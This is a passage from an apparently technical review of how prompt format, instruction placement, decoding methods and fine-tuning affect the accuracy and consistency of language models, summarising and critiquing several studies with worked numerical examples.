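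Moving text from the system prompt to the user turn changes its role and can also change its position in the prompt. Ni (2026) separated the two effects in *Position Matters More Than Channel* by adding a note recommending a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B almost always answered correctly. When the note simply named the answer, the error rate was 10.9% with the note in the system message and 21.7% with the note after the answer options. When the note gave a persuasive false argument, the error rate was instead higher with the note just before the question (67.2%) than after the options (40.4%). Moving the note from the end of the system message to the top of the user message, which changes only its role, changed the error rate by only a few points.

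Eliav's rules came before the essay task in both placements, so that experiment also mainly changed the role. Most of its effects are similarly modest. A developer who moves rules from the system prompt to the end of a long user message also changes their position and might see a larger effect. However, Ni tested only one model, and resisting bad advice is different from following an instruction.

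The best placement may also depend on how success is measured. In *SCOPE* (2025), a study of guidelines for AI agents, agents solved 46.1% of the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, when the guidelines were in the system prompt and 41.2% when they were in the user prompt. With the guidelines in the user prompt, the agents made fewer errors but tended to stop early, perhaps because they followed the guidelines too strictly. The percentages are consistent with a set of 165 tasks, which would make the gap eight tasks. Models that speak may need a different placement from those that write. In *Style Amnesia* (2025), most speaking models could not follow instructions about speaking style in the system message, so the researchers put the instructions in user messages instead.

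### Looking up facts in a long document

For the second experiment, Eliav wrote a program that generated a reference book about 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures. Because everything in the book is fictional, a model cannot answer from memory. The models received extracts with nominal lengths of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens and answered questions about them, such as the name of the star in the Flasb system. Only Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash received extracts longer than 128,000 tokens.

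Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of these questions correctly in every format. The formats separated only in longer extracts:

| Model and nominal length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, 128,000 | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |
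| Gemini Flash, 256,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini Flash, 512,000 | 100% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% |

No format was best throughout. Plain text was by far the worst for Haiku but the best for Sonnet 5 at 512,000 tokens. (The paper's discussion calls the table format worst or joint worst for Sonnet 5 at that length, but its results put it second.)

Each percentage comes from 60 answers, three attempts at each of 20 questions, so it carries less information than 60 separate questions would. Haiku's gap is still too large for chance to explain, with 23 right answers in plain text and 49 to 52 in the other formats. Gemini's best and worst formats differ by only three or four answers, about as many as one question contributes. The choice of questions probably explains the change in Gemini's format ranking between the two lengths, though Eliav treats the change as real. On a fixed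 set of questions asked at every length, Gemini's accuracy with markdown did not jump between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

The formats also differed in length, with plain text using the fewest tokens for the same facts. The extract with a nominal length of 128,000 tokens was 93,587 tokens in plain text, 114,256 in prose, 117,722 in markdown and 127,961 in a table. Haiku's recall was far worse with plain text even though it was the shortest format, so the extra tokens in the other formats don't explain the difference. Haiku may have struggled to tell where one entry ended and the next began without marked headings, though Sonnet 5 coped well without them.

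Length could explain part of Sonnet 5's result at 512,000 tokens, where plain text was both the shortest format and the best. But the table was 137,539 tokens longer than the plain text and still came second. The effects of format and length are hard to separate completely, because adding entries to the plain text until it was as long as the table would also add more facts for the model to confuse, and padding it with irrelevant text could itself lower accuracy.

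*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) controls for length in a related experiment on answer format. Asking for an answer in JSON makes the prompt longer, so the experiment included a prompt with equally detailed instructions in prose and no required format. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning, 80.7% with the detailed prose instructions and 52.5% with JSON. The longer instructions therefore lowered its score by 8 points, and the JSON format lowered it by another 28. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in all three conditions.

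### Refusals in place of invented answers

Eliav also asked about facts missing from the document and put false claims to the models, such as a wrong diameter for a star. In 5,760 answers about missing facts, the models never invented one. They agreed with a false claim only 19 times. Refusals to answer increased with length. Haiku refused none of the questions with a false claim at 2,000 tokens, 70.4% at 64,000 and 89.6% at 128,000. Sonnet 5's refusals rose from 15.4% at 2,000 tokens to 78.8% at 512,000, though not steadily, while Gemini's peaked at 35.0% at 256,000.

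The lack of invented answers is only limited evidence of careful reading, because a model that refused every question would also invent none. The refusals also don't show that the models could not find the facts, since at 64,000 tokens Haiku answered nearly all the direct questions correctly but refused most of the questions that contained a false claim.

Refusals also affect the comparison of formats. With markdown at 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 gave 40 right answers out of 60, and about 15 of the other 20 were refusals. When it did answer, it was right about 89% of the time, close to its overall score of 86.7% with plain text. The format may have changed how often the model refused more than how well it found the fact. Either way, a refusal is a failure of control for a user whose answer was in the document.

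### When the differences between formats appear

Eliav suggests that the spread in accuracy between formats widens as a document approaches the model's effective limit, not at any fixed length. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, the spread grew from 11.7 to 20.0 points for Sonnet 5 but only from 5.0 to 6.7 for Gemini, although both have context windows of a million tokens. Eliav proposes that Sonnet 5 has a lower effective limit, but the only evidence for that limit is the fall in accuracy it is meant to explain. The comparison covers two models and 20 questions at each length, so the idea is a hypothesis that others would need to test.

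Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern in *TQA-Bench*. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on databases made up of several linked tables, using 700 multiple-choice questions at each of four lengths. Many questions required counting or adding as well as finding a value. The formats included CSV, which separates values with commas, and HTML, the markup language of web pages. The table shows the average accuracy of the three models at each of the benchmark's nominal lengths.

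| Format | Tokens at the longest setting | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 41,700 | 48.1% | 47.0% | 40.6% | 35.4% |
| CSV | 29,300 | 44.1% | 39.5% | 33.7% | 34.8% |
| JSON | 45,400 | 37.3% | 34.3% | 28.7% | 28.5% |

CSV used about 30% fewer tokens than markdown but was less accurate, so extra length cannot explain its lower accuracy. At the 32,000 setting, all three models did better with HTML than with CSV, even though HTML used nearly three times as many tokens.

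Markdown's lead over CSV grew from 4 points to about 7, then almost disappeared at the longest setting, where accuracy was close to the 25% that guessing would score. In Eliav's experiment, the formats tied in short documents because nearly every answer was right. Task difficulty therefore affects when a difference between formats becomes visible, and a tie at one length does not rule out an effect at another.

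Two other experiments come closer to measuring steerability because they test whether models follow instructions. *LIFBench* (2024) varied the wording of instructions, not their layout, at six input lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. It tested 20 models on tasks such as retrieving items from a list and labelling documents, and a program scored the answers. Most models were less stable with longer inputs, but instability was measured as the standard deviation divided by the average score, so a lower average can look like a loss of stability even if the spread is unchanged. For example, a standard deviation of 0.05 is 6% of an average of 0.8 but 12.5% of an average of 0.4. The models' ability to follow rules about the format of the answer held up well at every length, while their ability to pick out the relevant parts of the input declined most.

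McMillan's experiment with coding agents varied the size of the instruction file together with the position of a rule and, separately, together with the number of files that held the instructions. Neither combination had a detectable effect on compliance, though the files were far shorter than the documents in which Eliav's formats produced different results.

### What a format costs in tokens

Eliav also divides accuracy by the number of tokens relative to plain text. On this measure, prose beats the table for Haiku at 128,000 tokens, where the two were equally accurate. But the measure gives a model that is right half the time the same score as one that is always right and uses twice as many tokens, and few users would give up that much accuracy to halve the token count. It is usually more sensible to find the formats that are accurate enough and then choose the one that uses the fewest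 tokens.

A more compact format can use far fewer tokens with little loss in performance. In *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of tables from telecommunications, markdown used 42% fewer tokens than HTML. Qwen2.5-32B scored 85.6% with HTML and 83.6% with markdown, while the Llama models did best with markdown. Token count can also determine whether a document fits in the prompt at all. Qiu and colleagues could not test HTML at their longest setting because some databases exceeded 128,000 tokens.

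When an agent searches files, the number of tokens it uses depends on what the searches return. In McMillan's study of database queries, markdown used 60% more tokens than YAML on average because each search returned more text. This difference disappeared when the prompt contained the whole database description. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the compact notation TOON used 1.14 times as many tokens as YAML for 10 tables and 2.12 times as many for 1,000, because the model needed more searches as the database grew. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio stayed at about 1.37. Format and length together changed how many tokens the agent used, but its accuracy at finding the right tables remained nearly perfect.

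A compact format can also lengthen the prompt if the model needs instructions for using it. *Notation Matters* (2026) describes an experiment by Matveev in which models wrote their output in TOON. For short outputs, the instructions explaining the notation could use up all the tokens that TOON saved, so it reduced total token use only when the output was long.

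## Prompting and decoding methods that steady the output

A developer who cannot retrain a model can rewrite the prompt, send it in several formats, or change how software picks an answer from the model's probabilities. Seleznyov and colleagues compared several of these remedies on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they measured the spread over ten formats with each remedy and with a baseline prompt that contained two solved examples. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant over all the tasks.

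### Subtracting the bias of a format

Some formats make a model favour one answer whatever the input. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, proposed estimating this bias from a batch of inputs and subtracting it:

```
bias(y) = average of ln P(y given input) over all inputs in the batch
choice  = the answer y with the highest  ln P(y given input) − bias(y)
```

Suppose a model labels film reviews, and in one format its average log probability is −0.3 for "positive" and −1.7 for "negative". It gives a new review a 60% chance of being positive and a 40% chance of being negative, or −0.51 and −0.92 as log probabilities. Without calibration, the label is "positive". Calibration subtracts the format's averages, which gives scores of −0.21 for "positive" and 0.78 for "negative", so the label becomes "negative" because the model gave "positive" a lower probability than it usually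 does in this format.

If a format shifts an answer's log probability by the same amount on every input, the subtraction cancels the shift exactly. It cannot correct errors that a format causes only on certain inputs.

Batch calibration significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight. It needs no training and almost no extra computation. But it needs a fixed list of answers, their probabilities, and a batch of similar inputs, which a user with a single question does not have.

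Calibration can also remove real information when one answer is more common than the others. Suppose 90% of the reviews are positive, and the model always assigns the right label a probability of 0.9. The average log probabilities are then −0.33 for "positive" and −2.08 for "negative". After calibration subtracts these averages, a review keeps the label "positive" only if the model originally assigned that label a probability of at least 85%. A review with an 80% probability of being positive is therefore labeled negative.

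Seleznyov and colleagues tested the effect of class imbalance by removing examples until one class made up 90% of each task. They ranked five methods, including the baseline, by a correlation measure that does not reward a model for always choosing the common class. Calibration's average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, the largest change of any method, which put it behind the baseline at 2.7.

### Combining answers from several formats

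A template ensemble asks the same question in N formats and averages the probabilities:

```
choice = the answer y with the highest  (1/N) × sum over formats of P(y given input, format)
```

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, tested ensembles of five prompt templates on TREC, a task that involves sorting questions by type. Ensembling raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy from 0.32 to 0.45, but Llama-2-70B's only from 0.41 to 0.42. Ensembling alone did not make either model's results steadier between runs, but combining it with calibration did.

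In the larger comparison, ensembles significantly reduced the spread on four of eight models but lowered accuracy. Seleznyov and colleagues traced the loss to individual formats that sometimes did badly and pulled down the average. For example, on a question with two possible answers, if two formats each give the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and a third gives it 0.05, the average is 0.42 and the ensemble chooses the wrong answer. A majority vote would choose the correct answer because two of the three formats give it the higher probability.

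Voting also works without access to probabilities, so the researchers used it for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the 52 tasks. The table includes two small open models for comparison.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Standard deviation over formats | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, single format | 0.563 | 0.052 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single format | 0.605 | 0.058 | 0.190 |
| DeepSeek V3, single format | 0.741 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
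| DeepSeek V3, majority vote | 0.742 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| GPT-4.1, single format | 0.624 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| GPT-4.1, majority vote | 0.625 | 0.005 | 0.018 |

The two larger models were already much steadier than the small ones, though their spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

In theory, voting can also make answers more accurate. If each of three formats is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is right whenever at least two of them are:

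```
0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896
```

This gain of almost 10 points disappears if the model gets the same questions wrong in all three formats. If it gets 10% of the questions wrong in every format and its other errors are independent, the vote is right 87% of the time.

Voting raised accuracy by only 0.1 points for each model. If errors had been independent, a vote over three formats that were each right 62% of the time would have been right about 68% of the time, so the formats must have failed mostly on the same questions. A vote over N formats also takes N times as much compute, so it is worth using when consistency matters in itself, but less so for raising accuracy.

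### Penalising unstable answers

Sensitivity-aware decoding gives up some probability in exchange for stability. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, subtract a penalty from each candidate's probability:

```
choice = the candidate y with the highest  α × P(y given input) − (1 − α) × s
```

The decoder scores each candidate as αp − (1 − α)s and chooses the highest. Here p is the candidate's probability, s is the variance of the model's output when the input changes slightly, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the probability counts. The penalty has to differ between candidates, because subtracting the same amount from all of them would not change the choice. With α at 0.7, a candidate with a probability of 0.50 and a variance of 0.20 scores 0.29, so the decoder would instead choose a steadier one with a probability of 0.45 and a variance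 of 0.02, which scores 0.31.

The method helped on some classification tasks, most of all when the prompt contained only the input and a slot for the answer. It did worse in the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues, where its average rank of 4.3 out of five was the worst of all. They used a simplified version that estimates the variance by replacing random tokens. Since the method also needs several runs for each answer, there is little reason to prefer it to calibration.

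### Stating the task clearly

Before correcting a model's probabilities, a developer should check that the prompt explains the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared minimal prompts, which give little or no instruction, with prompts that state the task and the permitted labels. It tested ten versions of each kind on five small models, before and after instruction tuning. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy varied by an average of 20 to 30 points across the minimal prompts, but only 2 to 3 points across the prompts that stated the task and labels.

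Clear instructions did not always help, and they lowered every model's accuracy on AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic. Adding two examples per label helped most consistently, especially with instruction-tuned models. Calibration had similar but slightly smaller and less consistent benefits, and combining the two was only a little better than using examples alone. Pecher and colleagues conclude that both methods address the model's uncertainty about what the task is.

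That conclusion seems to conflict with the gains from calibration in the larger comparison, where the baseline already included examples. But those prompts had two examples in total, not two per label. The studies also estimated the bias differently. Pecher and colleagues used the model's response to an empty input, while Seleznyov and colleagues used its responses to a batch of real inputs. A developer with good examples may therefore still want to try batch calibration if the classes are fairly balanced.

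### When there is no list of answers

Most of these methods do not work for open-ended writing. Calibration and averaging compare the probabilities of a few known answers, but a request for a summary has no short list of possible answers. Voting needs answers that can match, such as numbers or labels, and two good summaries will almost never be identical.

| Method | Model runs per answer | Needs probabilities | Where it applies |
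|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 1 | Yes | Fixed list of answers |
| Averaging over N formats | N | Yes | Fixed list of answers |
| Majority vote over N formats | N | No | Short answers that can match |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Several | Yes | Tested on classification |
| Best of N drafts | N | No | Writing that a program can score |
| Clearer, repeated or reordered instructions | 1 | No | Any request |

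Developers mostly have to rely on the prompt if they don't have formulas like those of Chang and colleagues to pick the best of several drafts. Xie and colleagues reduced variation in both code and creative writing by adding technical terms and explicit directions, but these additions also narrowed the user's request.

### Repeating the instructions

A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it. If the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without access to the question. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) therefore sent the whole prompt twice, so that the model could use all of the first copy when processing the second.

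When models did not reason step by step, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never significantly reduced it. In an extreme case, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at giving the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the gains did not come from the extra length.

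Repeating the prompt helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it, so repetition may also make the order of question and options matter less. With step-by-step reasoning, it made little difference (5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties), perhaps because such reasoning often begins by restating the request. Repetition doubles the input tokens, but it did not lengthen the answers, and it slowed responses only for Claude models on very long prompts. The method in *PARTREP* (2026) repeats only selected tokens but requires separate training for each model.

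These tests measured accuracy on models available in early 2025. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence more directly related to steerability. In its conversations about images, users gradually add rules about the form of the answers. The researchers tried repeating all the rules so far at the end of the input, while leaving the originals in place.

| Model | Rules followed, original input | Rules followed, repeated at the end |
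|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% |

The paper reports an average gain of 22.3 points. With the repetition, Claude followed slightly more of the rules than the people who wrote the reference answers, who followed 94%. Answers also became more reliable across runs. The share of turns where all four sampled answers followed every rule rose from 16% to 43% on average.

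Epstein and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was finding rules scattered through the conversation. But appending a list of the rules also puts them together and close to the answer, and either change could help by itself. In SEQUOR, models handled three constraints better when given all three together.

More recent evidence suggests that models often fail to apply a rule they can still state. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one standing rule per conversation. Whenever a model failed to follow it, they asked the model to state the rule in a separate copy of the conversation, and it could do so in 70 of 79 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures, but the proportion was similar without it. Asking for the rule is a strong cue, so this test may overstate how readily the models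 could recall it while writing.

Prepending the active rule recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens. This works only if the reminder is current. When the user had changed the rule but the software kept repeating the old one, models followed the old rule in 74.3% of cases, or 26 of what appear to be 35 tests. Updating the reminder reduced this to zero. The paper's more detailed figures warrant some caution, because its tables give GPT-5.4-mini an overall score of 98.4% but no score above 96% for any type of rule.

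Mittal's reminder had an even larger effect, restoring compliance to between 90% and 100%, but other changes to the prompt may have contributed. The revised prompt put the instruction first, under a heading that called it important, and ended with a general sentence telling the model to remember its formatting instructions. It also dropped the original writing task, so a model that previously had to write an essay and solve an arithmetic problem now only had to solve the problem. The average response fell from 624 tokens to 317. This could explain why compliance was often higher than with no added task.

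A second experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of the closing sentence better, because it compares prompts with and without it, each containing up to five formatting instructions. On average, the sentence raised the rate of perfect responses by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect in individual conditions ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but each condition had only about ten prompts, so two or three responses could account for these differences. Restating each rule, as Epstein and colleagues did, looks more promising than a general reminder, but neither study compared the two.

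### Putting the hardest instructions first

The order of a list of instructions can also matter. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, gave six models writing tasks with seven or nine verifiable constraints, arranged in different orders. They judged a constraint's difficulty by how often models failed to follow it, and scored each order by comparing every pair of constraints:

```
order score = (pairs with the harder one first − pairs with the easier one first) / all pairs
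```

The score is 1 when the constraints are ordered from hardest to easiest and −1 when they are ordered from easiest to hardest. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B with seven constraints. In one condition the prompt contained all seven, and in the other the user stated the task and then added the constraints over several turns.

| Condition and measure | Easiest first | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|
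| Single prompt, constraints followed | 53.3% | 61.0% |
| Single prompt, perfect-response rate | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Several turns, constraints followed | 44.5% | 70.7% |
| Several turns, perfect-response rate | 0.8% | 4.0% |

In a single prompt, much of the gain from putting hard constraints first came from a few types of constraint. The model answered in the requested language 67% of the time when hard constraints came first and 28% when they came last. It did slightly worse with the hardest first on constraints on the content, or on how the answer starts and ends.

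The result over several turns seems to reflect recency more than difficulty. Content constraints, the easiest, held in 87% of final answers when the user gave them late but only 17% when given early. Length constraints, the hardest, also held more often when they came late (63% compared with 44%). Giving the hardest constraints first worked better overall because coming early hurt compliance with the easy constraints more than with the hard ones.

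A developer cannot assume that the same order suits every model. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models had to include a list of words in a text. GPT-4 included the early words more often, and Llama-3-8B the late ones. Reordering is easy, so it makes sense to test two or three orders on the model being used.

### Giving the model fewer instructions at a time

An AI agent may have access to written procedures, called skills, for dozens of jobs. Yin and colleagues found that keeping one skill's description permanently in the prompt takes 50 to 280 tokens, so a hundred would add 5,000 to 28,000 tokens to every message. Their system loads a skill only when the user or the agent names it. They estimate that a model can reliably choose among fewer than 100 permanent descriptions, but they inferred this limit from other studies and did not test it. The drawback of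 loading on demand is that a skill has no effect if neither the user nor the agent names it.

Software can also supply an instruction when it is needed. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that receives short reminders just before the decisions they concern. The full instructions stay in the system prompt, so the agent still has them if a reminder fails to load. The reminders use fewer tokens than repeating the whole system prompt every few turns.

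Splitting a task over several calls is another way to reduce the instruction load. Based on results from Harada and colleagues, it might raise GPT-4o's perfect-response rate with ten instructions from 21% to 54%, but only if later edits preserved earlier results. They can fail badly at this, since most of the content constraints that Zeng and colleagues introduced early had disappeared from the final answers.

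Mittal recommends separate prompts for complex formatting requirements but did not test this. Du and colleagues used one call to extract the evidence and another to answer the question. The second call does not edit the first one's output, so it cannot break instructions that the first one followed in that output. When several calls must revise the same text, a program should recheck every verifiable instruction at the end.

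### Advice from model developers

Anthropic's advice to include examples in the prompt agrees with the results of Pecher and colleagues, though those results come from small models and classification tasks. Anthropic also suggests removing markdown from a prompt to get less of it in the answer. The format experiments by He, McMillan and Eliav do not test this, because they scored whether answers were correct or followed rules, not whether the answers copied the prompt's layout.

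OpenAI gives system and developer instructions precedence over user instructions when they conflict, but a model may still follow an instruction more reliably in the user turn when nothing conflicts with it. In Eliav's placement experiment, moving rules to the user turn helped some models and hurt others. In early tests of OpenDev, compliance was noticeably higher when reminders were sent as user messages rather than system messages. A reasonable compromise is to keep a lasting rule in the system prompt and repeat it in the user turn when it applies, as long as the software updates both copies when the rule changes.

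## Fine-tuning and activation steering

Prompting and decoding methods leave the model unchanged, so a developer has to apply them to every request. Fine-tuning trains the model further, and the effect stays in its parameters. Activation steering keeps the parameters fixed but changes the model's internal activations while it runs. Fine-tuning and activation steering both require more access to the model than prompting does. Seleznyov and colleagues point out that even companies that offer fine-tuning as a service usually give customers little control over the training method.

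### Training on one phrasing or many

In ordinary instruction tuning, all the examples in a dataset may use the same template. Training on several templates should teach the model that the choice of template does not matter. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested how well this works in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They took four models that were pretrained but not instruction-tuned (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B), trained them on 48 datasets, and tested them on 11 datasets with kinds of tasks absent from training. People wrote the templates, which differed in wording and structure. The main score was Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer in the same order.

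After training on one template per dataset, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 0.479 on the test data, but its scores on its best and worst templates differed by 0.419. Training on all the templates, with only one template in each batch (the examples used for a single update), raised its score on the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363, and Qwen3-0.6B's from 0.308 to 0.449. Training for longer on a single template did not help as much, so the gain came from the variety of templates and not just from extra updates.

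The 8B models gained less, and several multi-template methods significantly lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on its worst template. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of the average score.

Rouge-L may exaggerate this gap because it penalises correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, which was one of Hua and colleagues' objections to earlier studies. Sadrieh's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, uses the same models and test datasets and also scores the models by ranking the answer options by probability. With this scoring, the gaps between templates were smaller in all four models. But Sadrieh argues that users receive written answers, not rankings, and the models did answer in the requested form in the outputs that Sadrieh inspected by hand. So at least some of the variation occurs because the models' answers really change.

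The thesis also tests on the two small models how many templates are enough. Adding templates generally raised the average and worst-template scores and made answers to individual examples more consistent, but each further template helped less. Training on a single template never matched training on all the templates, and different models agreed on the best template for only about 30% of the datasets.

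Training on many templates helped most when the model was tested on templates it had seen in training. A developer who knows how users will format their requests should therefore train on those formats, since robustness to new ones is harder to achieve.

Sadrieh and Štefánik favour using one template per batch, while the thesis favours shuffling all the templates together. In the thesis, one template per batch worked better for Llama-3.2-1B, where it gained 5.9 points over single-template training and shuffling gained 4.1, but shuffling had the higher average on the other three models. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that separate batches keep conflicting updates apart, while the thesis suggests that some mixing helps the model generalise. Neither work tests its explanation directly. Both advise against putting every version of an example into the same batch.

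Examples in the prompt can sometimes do nearly as well as training. With four examples and no training, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.660, compared with 0.634 after single-template training and 0.673 after the best multi-template training. On the other three models, examples scored lower than single-template training. Examples also add tokens to every request, while training is done only once.

### Penalising inconsistent answers

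Training on many templates rewards the right answer under each template separately. PPCL, short for prompt perturbation consistency learning, also penalises the model when its output probabilities differ between templates:

```
loss     = ordinary training loss + λ × JS(p, q)
JS(p, q) = ½ × KL(p, m) + ½ × KL(q, m),   where m = (p + q) / 2
KL(p, m) = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / m)
```

Here p and q are the model's token probabilities under two templates, averaged over the positions in the answer, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the answer is a single token, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one template and 0.5 under the other, with the rest going to "no". The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is then about 0.10. It would be 0 if the probabilities matched and 0.69 if the model were certain of opposite answers. PPCL keeps the ordinary loss because the divergence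 is also 0 when the model gives the same wrong answer with equal confidence under both templates.

CoIN acts on the model's internal representations instead. It compares an example with the same example in another template, called the positive, and with different examples, called negatives. One of the negatives uses the original template, so the model cannot do well by grouping prompts that merely look alike. If s⁺ is the similarity to the positive and s⁻ the similarity to a negative, the penalty is:

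```
−ln [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + sum of e^(s⁻/τ) over the negatives) ]
```

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The thesis sets τ to 0.05, which makes the penalty sensitive to small differences in similarity. If the similarity to the positive is 0.8 and the similarity to each of two negatives is 0.7, the penalty is 0.24. If the similarity to each negative falls to 0.5, the penalty drops to 0.005.

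Neither CoIN nor PPCL reliably beat ordinary training on varied templates. CoIN had the highest average score on Qwen3-8B in Sadrieh and Štefánik's comparison. PPCL did best on Llama-3.1-8B in the thesis, but did worse on both Qwen models than training on the first template alone. Seleznyov and colleagues found that adding a version of PPCL's penalty to training on varied formats lowered accuracy and increased the spread.

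Sadrieh and Štefánik tested whether the penalties had their intended effect. On familiar tasks and templates, PPCL gave the two Llama models the most consistent probabilities of any method, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. Training on varied templates without a penalty had already cut the divergence to between a fifth and a half of its level under single-template training, so there was little left for the penalty to remove.

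CoIN had a large effect at the end of the answer, but not at the end of the prompt, where it is needed. At the last token of the answer, representations of the same example were more similar than those of different examples by 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for the other methods. At the end of the prompt, before the model answers, CoIN's advantage was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models it did worse than the best ordinary training. This may be because CoIN pulls together prompts that have the same answer and pushes apart prompts that have different answers. The model can therefore reduce the penalty by representing the answer it has just read, which does not help when it has yet to write one.

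To try to fix this in the two small models, the thesis applied CoIN's penalty at the end of the prompt. The difference in similarity at that position rose to 0.61, from 0.21 in one model and 0.08 in the other. The average score barely changed for Llama-3.2-1B and fell by 4.4 points for Qwen3-0.6B, and neither model became steadier. Across training methods, models that grouped prompts by content tended to score higher, but using the penalty to force this grouping did not improve either model.

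These experiments may understate how well both methods work, because Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned PPCL's λ only on the small models and took CoIN's settings from its original paper. Short answers also leave little room for two outputs to differ in the ways that longer texts can.

### Phrasings that pull in different directions

Sadrieh's thesis takes a different approach, based on its finding that the pairing of phrasing and example accounts for 54% of the variation within examples. If no phrasing is bad for every example, removing bad phrasings cannot solve the problem, so Sadrieh examined how different phrasings of the same example affect training.

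Each training step uses a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to make to each parameter. Different phrasings produce different gradients, and standard training averages them. For 57% of the parameters in Llama-3.2-1B, at least two phrasings gave gradients with opposite signs, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth. The conflict was strongest in the early layers.

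The 57% disagreement rate is well below chance. If five phrasings, about the average number in the training data, each pushed a parameter up or down at random, at least two would disagree 94% of the time. Averaging five unrelated gradients of equal size would shrink the gradient by 55%, whereas the observed reduction is a fifth. The phrasings therefore mostly agree on the overall direction but conflict on many individual parameters.

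Prompt-TIES, one of the two methods that the thesis proposes, resolves these conflicts before each update. It sets the smallest 20% of each phrasing's gradient to zero, chooses a sign for each parameter, and averages only the gradients with that sign. For example, suppose three phrasings give these gradients for one parameter, and none is small enough to be removed:

```
gradients:         0.4,  0.2,  −0.3

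plain average:     (0.4 + 0.2 − 0.3) / 3 = 0.1
merging by sign:   the sum is positive, so (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3
```

The sum of the gradients determines the sign, not the number of phrasings that share it. Gradients of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.5 have a negative sum, so the method would use −0.5 even though two of the three phrasings gave positive gradients. Prompt-DARE, the other method, removes a random 20% of each gradient instead of the smallest 20% and scales up the rest to compensate.

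In the two small models, both methods roughly halved the variance between phrasings of the same example. Llama-3.2-1B lost some accuracy, while Qwen3-0.6B became more accurate. The lowest variance among the small models, about 0.06, was still more than twice the lowest among the 8B models. A developer who can run a larger model may gain more from doing so than from merging gradients.

Merging did little to improve results on the worst template, because changes to individual answers mostly cancelled out in the averages. Sadrieh also examined six examples from COPA, a test of cause-and-effect reasoning, on which Llama-3.2-1B had been especially unstable after ordinary training on shuffled templates. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of the six, but one of those four answers was wrong.

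The measure behind the halved variance leaves out examples that a model never solves, so an unstable example that becomes consistently wrong drops out of the average and makes the model look steadier. This could explain part of the lower variance in Llama-3.2-1B, which lost accuracy, but is a less likely explanation for Qwen3-0.6B, which gained accuracy.

### Lighter training with LoRA

The gain from merging gradients disappeared in the two 8B models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA updates for different phrasings do not share a coordinate system, so comparing their signs parameter by parameter is not meaningful. But the models that received full fine-tuning were also smaller, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of LoRA from that of size. Full fine-tuning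 of an 8B model, or LoRA training of a small one, would help separate the two.

Merging parameters after training may work better. *LoRA Soups* (2024) trained separate sets of LoRA parameters on different prompt formats, merged two of the sets, and tested the result on a third format. It concludes that merging can make a model more robust to format, although two of the merging methods performed decently on only one test format. The formats differed only in details such as casing and separators.

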